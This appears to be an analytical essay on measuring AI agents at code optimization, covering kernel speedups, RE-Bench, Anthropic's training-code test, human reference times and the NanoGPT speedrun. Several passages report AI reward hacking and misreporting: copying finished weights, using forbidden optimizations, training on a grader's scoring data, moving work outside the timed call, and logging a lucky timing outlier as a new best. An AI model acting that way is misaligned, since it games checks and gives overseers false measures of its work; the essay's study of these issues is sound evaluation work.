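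Researchers can instead count every failure as 1x, as Poddar and colleagues did. *AscendGYM* (2026) does the same, and *JAXBench* (2026) also counts any kernel slower than the baseline as 1x. In one *JAXBench* comparison, a method solved one of five tasks, with a 1.42x speedup, so its average over all five was 1.07x.

For the vLLM operations, counting only the failures as 1x gives both systems an average of about 1.01x. Claude Code no longer looks worse, but its slow kernels still offset its fast ones. Counting the slow kernels as 1x too would give it a higher average.

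Averaging speedup over only the solved tasks can also make an improving agent look worse. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed an agent called GEAK as it revised its kernels. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2 to 30.7 percent, while their average speedup fell from 1.58x to 1.44x. Wang and colleagues conclude that revision improves correctness but not performance, but much of the fall came from adding newly repaired kernels to the average. In the first round of revisions, these had a speedup of 1.16x, compared with 1.58x for kernels that were already correct.

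If we count failures as 1x, the average over all tasks rises from 1.11x to 1.14x. This increase is tentative because the paper's main table gives a different final speedup for GEAK, 1.15x, without explaining the discrepancy. With that figure, the average would fall to 1.05x.

Another way to compare two systems is to use only the tasks both solved. With the model GLM-5.0, Claude Code and a rival agent, OpenCode, each had a speedup of 1.23x on the vLLM operations it solved. On the operations both solved, OpenCode's speedup was 1.12x and Claude Code's was 0.84x. This comparison used results from before the cheating checks, which may explain some of the change. It also leaves out the tasks that only one agent could solve.

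Results also depend on the number of attempts. *KernelBench-Verified* reports the fastest correct kernel out of five, which a user can match only by generating and testing five kernels. In Zang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 41 percent of 210 operations with one attempt and 57 percent with five. Its average speedup barely changed, from 0.70x to 0.68x, probably because the extra attempts added harder operations to the average.

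We can't calculate a best-of-many score from a single-attempt score. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4 percent of Level 2 problems with one attempt and on 37 percent with 100. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 4 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed on 98 percent of the problems. But some problems are nearly hopeless for a given model. On 34 convolution problems at Level 1, DeepSeek-V3 never produced a correct kernel in 100 attempts.

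### The same kernel on six GPUs

*KernelBenchX* also shows how much a speedup can depend on the hardware. Wang and colleagues tested five methods of generating kernels on 176 tasks and six NVIDIA GPUs. They timed each kernel 100 times after 25 warm-up runs and used the median. Of the correct kernels, 46.6 percent were slower than eager PyTorch, and the median speedup across all correct kernels was 1.0008x, which is almost no gain. The best method solved less than a third of the tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest agents of late 2026.

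For each kernel, Wang and colleagues divided its highest speedup across GPUs by its lowest. The median ratio was 2.15, which is about the ratio of a 1.5x speedup on one GPU to 0.7x on another. The mean was 2.73 and the largest was 21.4. On the A100, 18 percent of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76 percent on the L20.

Wang and colleagues timed PyTorch again on each GPU, so faster hardware alone doesn't explain these differences. A kernel's code fixes choices such as how much data each group of threads handles, and the best choice depends on the chip. None of the five methods received information about the hardware. The ratio exaggerates the difference a user should expect between two particular GPUs, because it compares the best and worst of six and includes some timing noise.

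The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found a smaller difference between GPUs in 2025, when DeepSeek-R1's Level 2 kernels beat PyTorch on 36 percent of problems on one GPU and 47 percent on another. A speedup measured on an A100 is therefore weak evidence of the speedup on an L20, and anyone with a different GPU needs to time both the kernel and the baseline again.

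## What a human reference time adds

Anthropic estimates that a 4x speedup takes about one hour of human work on its kernel test and four to eight hours on its training-code test. Human reference times can show such differences in difficulty, but they come in several forms, and many published ones are estimates.

### Ways to measure the human side

Suppose a tester wants to compare an agent with engineers at speeding up a slow script. She could measure how long an engineer needs to make it four times faster. Everyone understands a result in hours, but some engineers may never reach that speedup. If three of five engineers succeed after 4, 5 and 7 hours and the other two give up after 8, the average for those who succeeded is 5.3 hours, which leaves out the two who found the task hardest. The median for all five is 7 hours, and the tester can calculate it without knowing how long the other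 two would have needed.

She could instead give everyone eight hours and record how fast their programs run at the end. This comparison includes everyone, since an engineer who makes no progress still scores 1x. But an agent that leads after two hours may trail after eight, so the winner can depend on the time limit.

The easiest human reference to obtain is one expert's finished solution. The tester can time it again on any machine and compare it directly with the agent's program. This shows which program is faster, but not how long the expert took to write the solution, unless somebody recorded the time.

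The most informative comparison plots the best valid result after each hour of work for both people and agents. The curves show how long each took to reach a 4x speedup, how large the speedup was after eight hours, and whether progress had stopped. Such curves are rare. METR notes that most good benchmarks of AI research ability have either no human baseline or only a human score at 8 or 40 hours.

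### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench (2024) is one of the few benchmarks with human performance curves. It has seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The goal of one task, Optimize LLM Foundry, is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) while leaving the resulting model essentially unchanged.

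The tasks have different units, so RE-Bench puts every result on a common scale:

score = (result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

The starting code scores 0 and a human-written reference solution scores 1. A better solution than the reference scores above 1.

METR reports that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. It suggests this could be because agents can find only some kinds of improvement. They would find those quickly and then run out, and in a second run they would mostly find the same ones again. People are slower at first but continue to make progress.

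It therefore matters whether an agent's long time budget is one continuous run or many short attempts. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, it split a total of 32 hours per task into 16 separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. A person who works for 32 hours can build on everything learned so far. The agent starts afresh 16 times, which suits a system that does its best work early, and it also gets 16 chances to be lucky. In one task the agent can't see its own score and couldn't know which attempt to keep, so Google DeepMind sensibly used the average there instead of the maximum.

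Later models have done much better than the agents of 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 for the model in Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On Optimize LLM Foundry, the model cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94 seconds.

How far ahead of the human solution is that? Here are three reasonable answers:

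| Measure | Human reference | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved | 206 | 253 | 1.23 |
| Doublings of speed | 1.67 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| Speedup over starting code | 3.2x | 6.4x | 2.0 |

Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human-normalized score, which fits the last row. If we put seconds into the RE-Bench formula, the score is only 1.23. A reader who has the three running times can ignore the scale and see that the model's program is twice as fast as the expert's.

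This task is also easy to cheat on, because a program can copy the finished weights (the model's internal numbers) from the original run instead of training. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR reported reward-hacking rates of almost 100 percent on this task, and OpenAI's o3 often reward-hacked across the benchmark. Copying the weights would probably take far less than 47 seconds, so this exploit is unlikely to explain Gemini's time. But if an agent did copy them, comparing its time with human hours would be meaningless, because the humans spent those hours on work the agent skipped.

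Pass rates show the same rise. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published logs, o1-preview passed 1 percent of its attempts, GPT-5 38 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 97 percent. Newer models don't always score higher; GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25 percent. Once a model passes nearly every time, its pass rate can't show much further improvement.

Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for automating AI research. This is consistent with an average above 1 because the reference for each task is one solution to a short, well-defined problem, while the capability Google DeepMind is watching for is the ability to do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

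### Hour equivalents in system cards

Anthropic has published the most explicit conversions from speedups to hours. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has three for the kernel test and one for the training test, which runs on a CPU:

| Test | Speedup | Human work | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 4x | 1 hour | 399x (best run) |
| Kernel | 200x | 8 hours | |
| Kernel | 300x | 40 hours | |
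| Training code | above 4x | 4–8 hours | 52x (average) |

The hours appear to be estimates rather than measurements. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic introduces the first two kernel figures with "We estimate". The 4x speedup on the training test has a firmer basis, because an expert wrote a reference solution that reached it. But in describing the two tests, Anthropic doesn't say who set the hours, how many people they consulted, or whether they timed anyone.

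In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says more flatly that a skilled researcher "would need four to eight hours" to reach 4x, and calls this a like-for-like comparison with the model. Both may well start from the same code, but the model's speedup was measured, while the human hours are apparently an estimate. The company's hiring test is better evidence about people, since candidates worked on it against a clock.

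Rough estimates were good enough when Anthropic used these tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. A model that couldn't match a day of an expert's work on a small script was not about to automate AI research, whether that work really took four hours or twelve. Models now exceed nearly all the thresholds, so Anthropic reports the scores only to compare models and no longer uses them in its safety decision. The estimates need to be more precise when readers use a threshold to convert a speedup into hours of human labor.

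The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how unstable such a rate can be. Its best kernel speedup was 190x with Anthropic's standard software around the model, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427x with an experimental version of that software, well past the 40-hour mark. The second kernel was about 2.2 times as fast as the first, but the equivalent human time was at least five times as long. Anthropic took this as a sign that its standard software had been limiting the model's performance.

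In a test by outside testers, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project. Nobody had timed people on the full task, but the testers had human results on a simplified version. From these they estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement the four insights. This estimate is better than a guess, but the simplified version may have left out what makes the full task slow.

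OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* estimates that the tasks in Expert-SWE, the company's internal set of long coding tasks, take a human a median of 20 hours. This is the time to finish a whole task, so it doesn't convert a speedup into hours. The model's system card, *GPT-5.5*, covers self-improvement with three other tests: Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench and an internal evaluation of research debugging.

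### From 4x to 52x

If a person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x on the training test, it doesn't follow that 52x is worth 13 times as much work, or 52 to 104 hours. Suppose two engineers both reach 4x after six hours. The first keeps finding improvements that double the speed every three hours. The second starts faster but is approaching a limit of 10x, perhaps because he doesn't know the techniques that would take him further.

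| Hours | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2x | 2.8x |
| 6 | 4x | 4x |
| 12 | 16x | 5.5x |
| 18 | 64x | 6.4x |
| 78 | – | 8.8x |

The first engineer's speedup after t hours is 2^(t/3), and the second's is 1 + 9t/(t + 12). The first passes 52x after about 17 hours, but the second never reaches it and is still below 9x after 78 hours (13 times six). A tester who knew only that both had reached 4x in six hours couldn't tell them apart. Even the table's first row would mislead her, because the engineer who is ahead after three hours is the one whose speedup levels off.

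Anthropic's kernel estimates don't follow a proportional rule either. Anthropic estimates that an engineer would need one hour to reach 4x, 8 hours to reach 200x and 40 hours to reach 300x. Scaling proportionally from the first estimate would give 50 hours for 200x, and scaling from the second would give 12 hours for 300x. Going from 200x to 300x makes the program only 1.5 times faster, yet it takes four times as long as everything before it. Counting doublings doesn't work much better. At two doublings an hour, the rate implied by the first estimate, an engineer would reach 300x in just over four hours.

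We should expect speedups to get much harder to find as a program nears the limit of its hardware, but this doesn't happen everywhere. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the effort behind each successful contribution seems to have stayed roughly stable since January 2025, which surprised METR. The speedrun still shows why hours measured on one task shouldn't be applied to another. METR very roughly estimates that each 1 percent improvement there takes 16 hours of labor. If that rate held up to a 4x speedup, the total would be about 2,200 hours, compared with four to eight hours on Anthropic's much less optimized code.

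The model's average speedup of 52x and the expert's 4x are measured against the same baseline, so we can tell without converting either figure into hours that the model's programs run about 13 times faster on average than the expert's. Anthropic calls the model "superhuman" at this part of research, which is fair if the comparison is with a day of one expert's work. We don't know how fast the code would be if a good engineer spent a month on it, and the expert may have stopped at 4x because that was enough for a reference.

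### Choices that move the yardstick

Human reference times depend heavily on who does the work. Anthropic measures the kernel test in "human-effort" hours in one system card and "human-expert-hours" in the next, and an average programmer might need several times as long as a specialist in the chip. Familiarity with the code also matters. In Anthropic's hiring test, a colleague who already knew the code would have had about twice as long to improve it as a typical candidate. For a company choosing between an agent and the engineer who wrote the code for a job, that engineer's time is the relevant one.

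The best two-hour candidate also used AI tools, which complicate the comparison further. As these tools improve, human reference times may fall even if people's own skills don't change, and a time from 2024 may be far too long for an engineer in late 2026. Banning the tools would keep reference times comparable from year to year, but the times would reflect a way of working that many engineers have given up. Testers with the budget should time people both with and without an agent. METR expects a person with an agent to outperform either alone if the person uses the agent well, but it also cites evidence that AI help can make people's performance worse.

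The human and the agent should get the same number of attempts. For most of the tests in its Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic ran 30 trials and reported the highest score, though the training test uses the average. It would be fairer to compare the agent's highest score with the best of several people, or its average with a single expert's result.

People and agents also stop for different reasons. An engineer usually stops when the paid hours run out or the result seems good enough. The software around Anthropic's models repeatedly prompts them to check whether they can do more, which raises their scores but can also lead them to break the rules. Anthropic dropped two restricted versions of the kernel test because this prompting often led models to use forbidden optimizations. An engineer who followed the restrictions would have looked slow compared with those models.

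Extra agent effort also doesn't always produce anything. After one optimization job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a 7.473-microsecond outlier as a new best. Anthropic lists this case among the model's shortcomings. If we counted those runs as effort, the agent would seem to need a long time for its last 1.4 percent, even though the program hadn't changed.

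Finally, the tester has to choose a unit for the budget. Anthropic asked two researchers and a group of Claude agents to work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, the researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing (Anthropic). If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours. At $150 an hour, the wage METR uses for speedrun contributors, the researchers' time would have cost $12,000, so the agents' budget was 1.5 times as large in dollars, before counting the researchers' computing. The agents' lead is large enough that it might remain if the budgets were equal in hours or in dollars, but we would need both curves to be sure.

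Timing people is affordable for short tasks. Five engineers working eight hours each at $150 an hour would cost $6,000, less than the $10,000 METR allowed for a single agent on the speedrun. Having the same five engineers check the claim that 300x on the kernel test takes 40 hours would cost $30,000, which may be one reason companies estimate instead. The test program already times every version, so the tester can get the whole curve of speedup over time at no extra cost by saving each engineer's best valid result as they work. The engineers should continue past the 4x target, because nobody has measured the hours beyond it.

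## Comparing successive models on one fixed task

Comparing two models on the same task doesn't require an estimate of human hours. Both models start from the same code, so the comparison only requires measuring how fast their programs run. Anthropic repeated one such test for most of its major releases from May 2025 to June 2026. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026.

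### The training-code test

The agent gets a program that trains a small language model on a CPU and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness tests. In its latest version of the task, Anthropic runs about 30 independent trials per model. It calculates the speedup for each trial by dividing the baseline's training time by the fastest time the model achieved with every test passing, then averages the speedups.

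Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* explains that the company chose training code because many improvements to it are possible, some small and some very large. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model whose average speedup exceeded the expert's 4x.

The table shows the figures Anthropic published at or near each release, followed by the results from June 2026, when it ran ten models under the same conditions:

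| Model | Earlier figure | June 2026 run | Doublings in the June run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.8x | 3.95x | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5x | 3.34x | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5x | 6.55x | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 16.45x | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x | 30.75x | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3x | 35.52x | 5.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9x | 60.81x | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8x | 50.67x | 5.7 |
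| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.64x | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.61x | 6.1 |

Anthropic repeated the test because it had found a bug. The earlier trials ran on cloud machines that could have any of several types of CPU, so a model's speedup depended partly on which type it got. In June, every model ran on the same type.

The correction greatly changed some comparisons between neighboring models. In the earlier figures, Opus 4.6 was well ahead of Sonnet 4.6 and practically level with Opus 4.7. In the June run, Opus 4.6 was behind Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.7's programs were 1.65 times as fast as Opus 4.6's. Anthropic doesn't say how much of each change was due to the CPUs and how much to chance.

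Some published figures also differ between system cards. In the June card, Anthropic lists the published value for Mythos Preview as 42.42x, though the model's own card has 51.91x, and lists 30.09x for Opus 4.6 instead of 34x. Anthropic doesn't explain either difference, but it does correct the Sonnet 4.6 card, which had mistakenly printed 16.53x, the same figure as for Opus 4.5.

Mythos Preview's programs were between 14 and 19 times as fast as Opus 4's, depending on which figures we use, or about four doublings in either case. The rise over the year is far too large for the CPU bug to explain, but a difference of 20 or 30 percent between two models in the older figures means very little.

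### The test in the 2026 system cards

In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, Anthropic said it was discontinuing the set of tests that includes this one because models had passed nearly all of its thresholds, but it kept reporting the tests with no maximum score. The training-code result appears in the April card for Mythos Preview and the June card for Mythos 5, which Anthropic also released as Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

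The series seems to end there. Anthropic writes in its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it did not run these tests because they no longer played a significant part in its safety decision. It instead reported results from CoBench, an internal test in which a model sees Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved.

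Anthropic probably left the test out of the card again for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, though the evidence is indirect. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card in order in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and his headings on AI research include a general capability index and METR's outside testing, but not the task results. METR's testing is in section 2.3.6, as it was in the 5.1 card. In the June card, which had task results, it was in section 2.3.8.

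Models pass this test easily, so dropping it makes sense for safety decisions. It was still useful for tracking progress, because it had no maximum score, Mythos 5 had just set a new high, and Anthropic had only recently run all the models on the same hardware.

### Does the starting code cancel out?

Anthropic reports the rise from 3x to 52x in the main text of *When AI builds itself*. In a footnote, it cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and "should not be read as a real-world training speedup."

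Engineers have already tuned the code for a large training run, which also uses many specialized chips instead of one CPU. Much of the speedup an agent can get on a small, slow script is therefore no longer available, as the small improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun suggest.

Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative. When both models start with the same code, that code's running time cancels out, so the speedups of 52 and 3 mean that Mythos Preview's programs ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's.

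This is correct for the programs the models actually wrote. But with different starting code, the models might have written different programs. Suppose the original takes 60 minutes, so that Opus 4's program takes 20 minutes and Mythos Preview's takes 1.15. Suppose also that Mythos Preview always ends up with the same program, and that a model returns the starting code if it can't improve it. Here are the results for five possible starting programs:

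| Starting code | Opus 4 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 60 minutes | 3x | 52x | 17 |
| Ten times slower, with waste both models remove | 30x | 520x | 17 |
| Ten times slower, with waste only Mythos Preview removes | 3x | 520x | 173 |
| The expert's solution, 15 minutes | 1x | 13x | 13 |
| Highly tuned code, 1.5 minutes | 1x | 1.3x | 1.3 |

Waste that both models remove cancels out of the ratio between their speedups, as Anthropic's argument requires, but waste that only the newer model can find makes the ratio much larger. Good starting code makes the gap between the models look smaller. The factor of 17 therefore depends on the program as well as on the two models. Anthropic could test how much the program matters by giving several models a second starting point, such as the expert's 4x solution. The models from Opus 4.5 onward all average well above 4x, so the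 ratios between them should stay about the same if the original program isn't distorting the comparison.

The factor of 17 also compares average speedups, which give fast runs a lot of weight. If half of a model's trials reach 100x and the other half reach 4x, the average speedup is 52x. On the 60-minute job, though, those programs would take 0.6 and 15 minutes, an average of 7.8 minutes, which is only 7.7 times faster than the original. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its caveat, and reporting a median or geometric mean next to the average would show whether it matters for this comparison.

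### Multiples or doublings

Mythos Preview's 52x speedup is 13 times the expert's 4x. The model's speedup equals 5.7 doublings and the expert's equals 2. The model cut training time by 98 percent and the expert by 75 percent. The gap looks very large as a ratio of speedups, moderate in doublings and small in time saved.

The model's lead over the expert can be reported as a factor of 13 or, equivalently, as 3.7 doublings, because neither figure depends on how slow the starting code was. The ratio of their doublings, 5.7 to 2, does depend on it, so it is not a reliable measure of relative progress. If the original had been ten times slower and both had removed the extra waste, the speedups would be 520x and 40x, or 9.0 and 5.3 doublings. The difference would still be 3.7 doublings, but the ratio would fall from nearly 3 to 1.7.

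The expert's 4x may also need updating. Anthropic lists new June results for ten models but none for the expert's solution, which might not run at exactly 4x on the new hardware. This barely affects the comparison with Mythos Preview, but it could change whether Opus 4 matches the expert. Opus 4's earlier average of 2.8x was clearly below 4x, but its June average of 3.95x is almost equal to it.

The choice of scale also changes when progress seems to have been fastest. These are the gains in the June run:

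| From | To | Added to the multiple | Doublings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 14.3 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 30.1 | 1.0 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | 8.8 | 0.2 |

A chart of the speedup multiples shows progress accelerating until Mythos Preview, which made the largest jump. On a chart of doublings, the jump to Opus 4.5 is the largest, and the later gains are smaller. The chart of doublings is better for judging the pace because speedups multiply. From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, speed doubled about every 2.8 months. At that rate, a model released two months later would have scored about 100x, but Mythos 5 averaged 70x.

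### Budgets and early stopping

Scores on the same task can change from one model to the next for reasons other than skill at optimization. Opus 4.8 averaged 32.64x, well below the 50.67x of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic examined the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically made one more round of improvements, judged the result sufficient and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so it probably had much the same ability but used it less consistently.

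If a newer model gets more tokens or more hours than an older one, part of its lead may come from the extra attempts. In that case, the older model would narrow the gap when given the same budget. Testers can rule this out by giving every model the same budget and plotting the best valid speedup against the tokens used.

Fixing the budget isn't enough when a model stops before using all of it. Anthropic controlled for this on a different test, ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Each model had up to 300 turns. In one set of runs it could stop at any time, and in the other the software prompted it to continue if it stopped before fully succeeding. Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.62 of the 16 milestones without the prompts and 10.14 with them, so early stopping made little difference there. The same pair of runs on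 the training-code test would show how much of Opus 4.8's drop came from stopping early.

A limit can also be accidental. In April, Anthropic reported that a bug had restricted models to 200,000 tokens of context, the text they can work with at once, even if they could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6 without the restriction, and the training score in the new table was still 34x. The bug therefore doesn't seem to have affected this result, but finding that out required repeating the test.

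### Better agent software

New software around a model can improve its score as much as a new model does. Experimental software raised Opus 4.6's kernel result from 190x to 427x, and four months later Anthropic reported 431x for Mythos 5 with the standard software. A reader comparing 427x with 431x would conclude that the models had hardly improved between February and June. If Anthropic had used the experimental software with the new model, readers might have credited the model with an improvement that came from the software.

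Keeping the old software for every model is only a partial control, because it may hold a newer model back. It is better to test the old and new models with both versions of the software. If both models improve by the same factor when the software changes, that factor comes from the software and the rest of the difference comes from the models. If only the newer model improves, a single figure can't describe the difference between the models, and the tester should report all four results.

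### Practice on similar tasks

A developer that trains its models on many optimization problems will probably see higher scores on this task. The skill is real, but the score becomes a poor guide to how the model will do on tasks it hasn't practiced. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. In its report, which Anthropic reprints in the September card, METR considered it plausible that the models' training had been "specifically optimized" for similar tasks.

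The models scored almost the same on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, Opus 5 scored 161 and Mythos 5 scored 159, with margins of error much larger than these differences. In METR's tests of open-ended research and conceptual reasoning, Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level. We would expect training on similar tasks to produce this pattern of a large gain on one kind of task and small gains elsewhere. But the model may instead have become better at any work with a clear score and plenty of feedback, which METR describes as a particular strength of current models.

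New tasks could help separate the two explanations. They should also have a clear score and fast feedback, but involve unfamiliar work, such as speeding up a simulation or a database. If the gain disappears on these tasks, practice on similar tasks is the likely reason. Anthropic also controls what its models train on, so it could keep its own test and close copies of it out of the training data, and state in each card that it has done so.

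### Published solutions

Anthropic's test is private, so a model is unlikely to have seen solutions to it. Exposure to solutions is a greater risk in public contests such as the speedrun, where anyone can read the record programs. Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and may have learned from any record published before then.

A model that relies on a published solution would probably write code that closely resembles it. Scores would also jump between models whose training data ends before the solution was published and those whose data ends later. Testers can look for both signs and can also change the task enough that the published solution no longer works. A model that has memorized the program will probably score much lower on the changed task than one that understands the technique, which should be able to adapt it.

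### Undetected exploits

Exploits are a particular problem for trends because a newer model may find one that older models missed, and the higher score then looks like progress. Besides moving work outside the timed call in the training-code test, Mythos Preview found the grader's scoring data in a forecasting task and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic had not seen this second exploit before in these tests.

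Anthropic's software checks every transcript, but people review only the top-scoring runs. That works well for the kernel test, where the score is the best run, but it is less reliable when the score is an average. Suppose 24 of 30 runs have real speedups that average 45x, with a best of 90x, and the other six have false speedups of 80x that the software misses. The average would be 52x instead of 45x, and reviewers who looked only at the best run would find nothing wrong.

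Testers can reduce this risk by also reading a random sample of ordinary runs. When they add a check, they should apply it to the older models' saved programs too. Otherwise the newer model faces a stricter test, and the trend will look too flat.

### The ceiling

As programs approach the fastest time the CPU allows, even a much better model can score only slightly higher. If the limit for the training-code test were 80x, a successor could improve on Mythos 5's 70x average by a factor of at most 1.15.

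The best runs of different models may be starting to bunch together on the kernel test, which is one sign of a ceiling. The best results are 372x for Opus 4.7, 399x for Mythos Preview, 427x for Opus 4.6 with the experimental software and 431x for Mythos 5, so the slowest program takes only about 16 percent longer than the fastest. On the training-code test, the small gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could also be due to a ceiling. But Anthropic found only a modest difference between these two models on its capability index, so the gain may be small because the models are similar.

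A calculated hardware limit, like those for GPU kernels, would help only if every valid program had to do the same calculations. Anthropic could learn more by giving the next model the fastest valid program so far as its starting code. A real improvement would prove the program wasn't at the limit. If several strong models failed to improve it, it would more likely be at the limit, though they might all be missing the same idea.

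## Starting agents from the best human result

When agents start from the fastest published program, the tester no longer has to wonder how much easily removed waste is left in the code, because skilled people have already looked for it. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun publish the full program behind every record, which makes such tests possible.

### From 45 minutes to 86 seconds

The contest grew out of a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2024 to train the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives its training time as the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants still use the same hardware and aim for the same target, a loss of 3.28 on web text that the model doesn't train on. They can change nearly everything else, including the model's architecture, the optimizer,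 the kernels and the way data reaches the GPUs. The code for each record becomes the starting point for the next.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31x. METR sorted the records by where the main idea came from and calculated the combined speedup of each group:

| Source of the idea | Example | Speedup | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a library of fast kernels | 6.7x | 2.7 |
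| Adapted from existing work | Skip connections borrowed from an image model | 3.0x | 1.6 |
| Invented in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6x | 0.7 |

More than half of the doublings came from ideas developed elsewhere. The original program lacked many techniques that researchers had already published, and adding one often took only a few hours. Record 12 gained 30 percent mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones. PyTorch's developers had already done the serious work of building it.

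METR estimates that the first $50,000 or so of contestants' labor cut training time from 45 minutes to just over three, a speedup of about 14x, and that the next $200,000 brought a further 2.3x. The cost of each 1 percent cut in training time rose from about $200 to about $2,500. Contestants also had to come up with more of the ideas themselves. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

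The $200 excludes the cost of the original research, so it covers only catching up with existing work. An agent that started from the 45-minute program and knew the literature could also report a 6.7x speedup without any new ideas.

### Reproducing known records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned part of this history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the program behind one record and tries to achieve the gain of the next. It may also get hints, which range from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. The score is the fraction of the human gain that the agent recovers:

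fraction recovered = (old record time − agent's time) ÷ (old record time − new record time)

If the human record falls from 204 seconds to 188.5, an agent that starts at 204 and reaches 196.25 has recovered half of the gain and scores 0.5. A score above 1 means the agent's program is faster than the new human record.

Reasoning models from early 2025 struggled to reproduce the known improvements even with detailed hints. That result is now mostly of historical interest. In 2026, when METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 an old record program, the model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and listed several from memory. Such recall is hard to distinguish from research skill in a benchmark where agents must rediscover public records.

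The score would also be unreliable for later records, where the gains are small. One contestant cut the time from 169 seconds to 168.7. A timing error of 1 percent on that task, or 1.7 seconds, would change an agent's score by more than 5.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents with people by cost. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. To find it, METR plots the agent's best valid result against its total spending on model calls and GPU time, then adds a line showing the improvement that the same money would buy in human labor. Agents tend to start above the line and later fall below it, and the horizon is the spending level at which they cross it.

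If people need $2,500 for each 1 percent, for example, $3,300 buys 1.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's curve crosses the human line at that budget, so its horizon is $3,300. The agent is a better use of the money than a person only below $3,300.

The $2,500 comes from two sources. METR interviewed two contributors, who estimated they spent 142 hours on six records. Those records together cut training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from its code changes and the discussion around them. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 percent, but they were lower than the contributors' estimates for the six records, so METR multiplied them all by 1.58. The result was about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded up.

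The two estimates look closer than they are because METR used the interviews to correct the model. The correction rests on six records, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone would put the price between about $1,600 and $3,900. Opus 4.6 was also inaccurate on individual records. It estimated about 7 hours for one that had taken its contributor 40, most of them spent reading and running experiments that left little trace in the code.

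The estimate leaves out a lot of work too. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent roughly 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations, on top of the hours he assigned to particular records. METR's total for everyone's work on the contest up to April 2026 is 1,650 hours, so including his 500 would add about 30 percent. The total also excludes people who tried but never set a record. These gaps all understate the work behind human progress, which makes the agents' horizons look shorter.

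### What the agents found from record 78

METR started six models from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the money went to GPU experiments. Agents had been tempted to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR kept the clock and the loss calculation in files the agents couldn't edit. The test program also checked that no training had taken place before the clock started.

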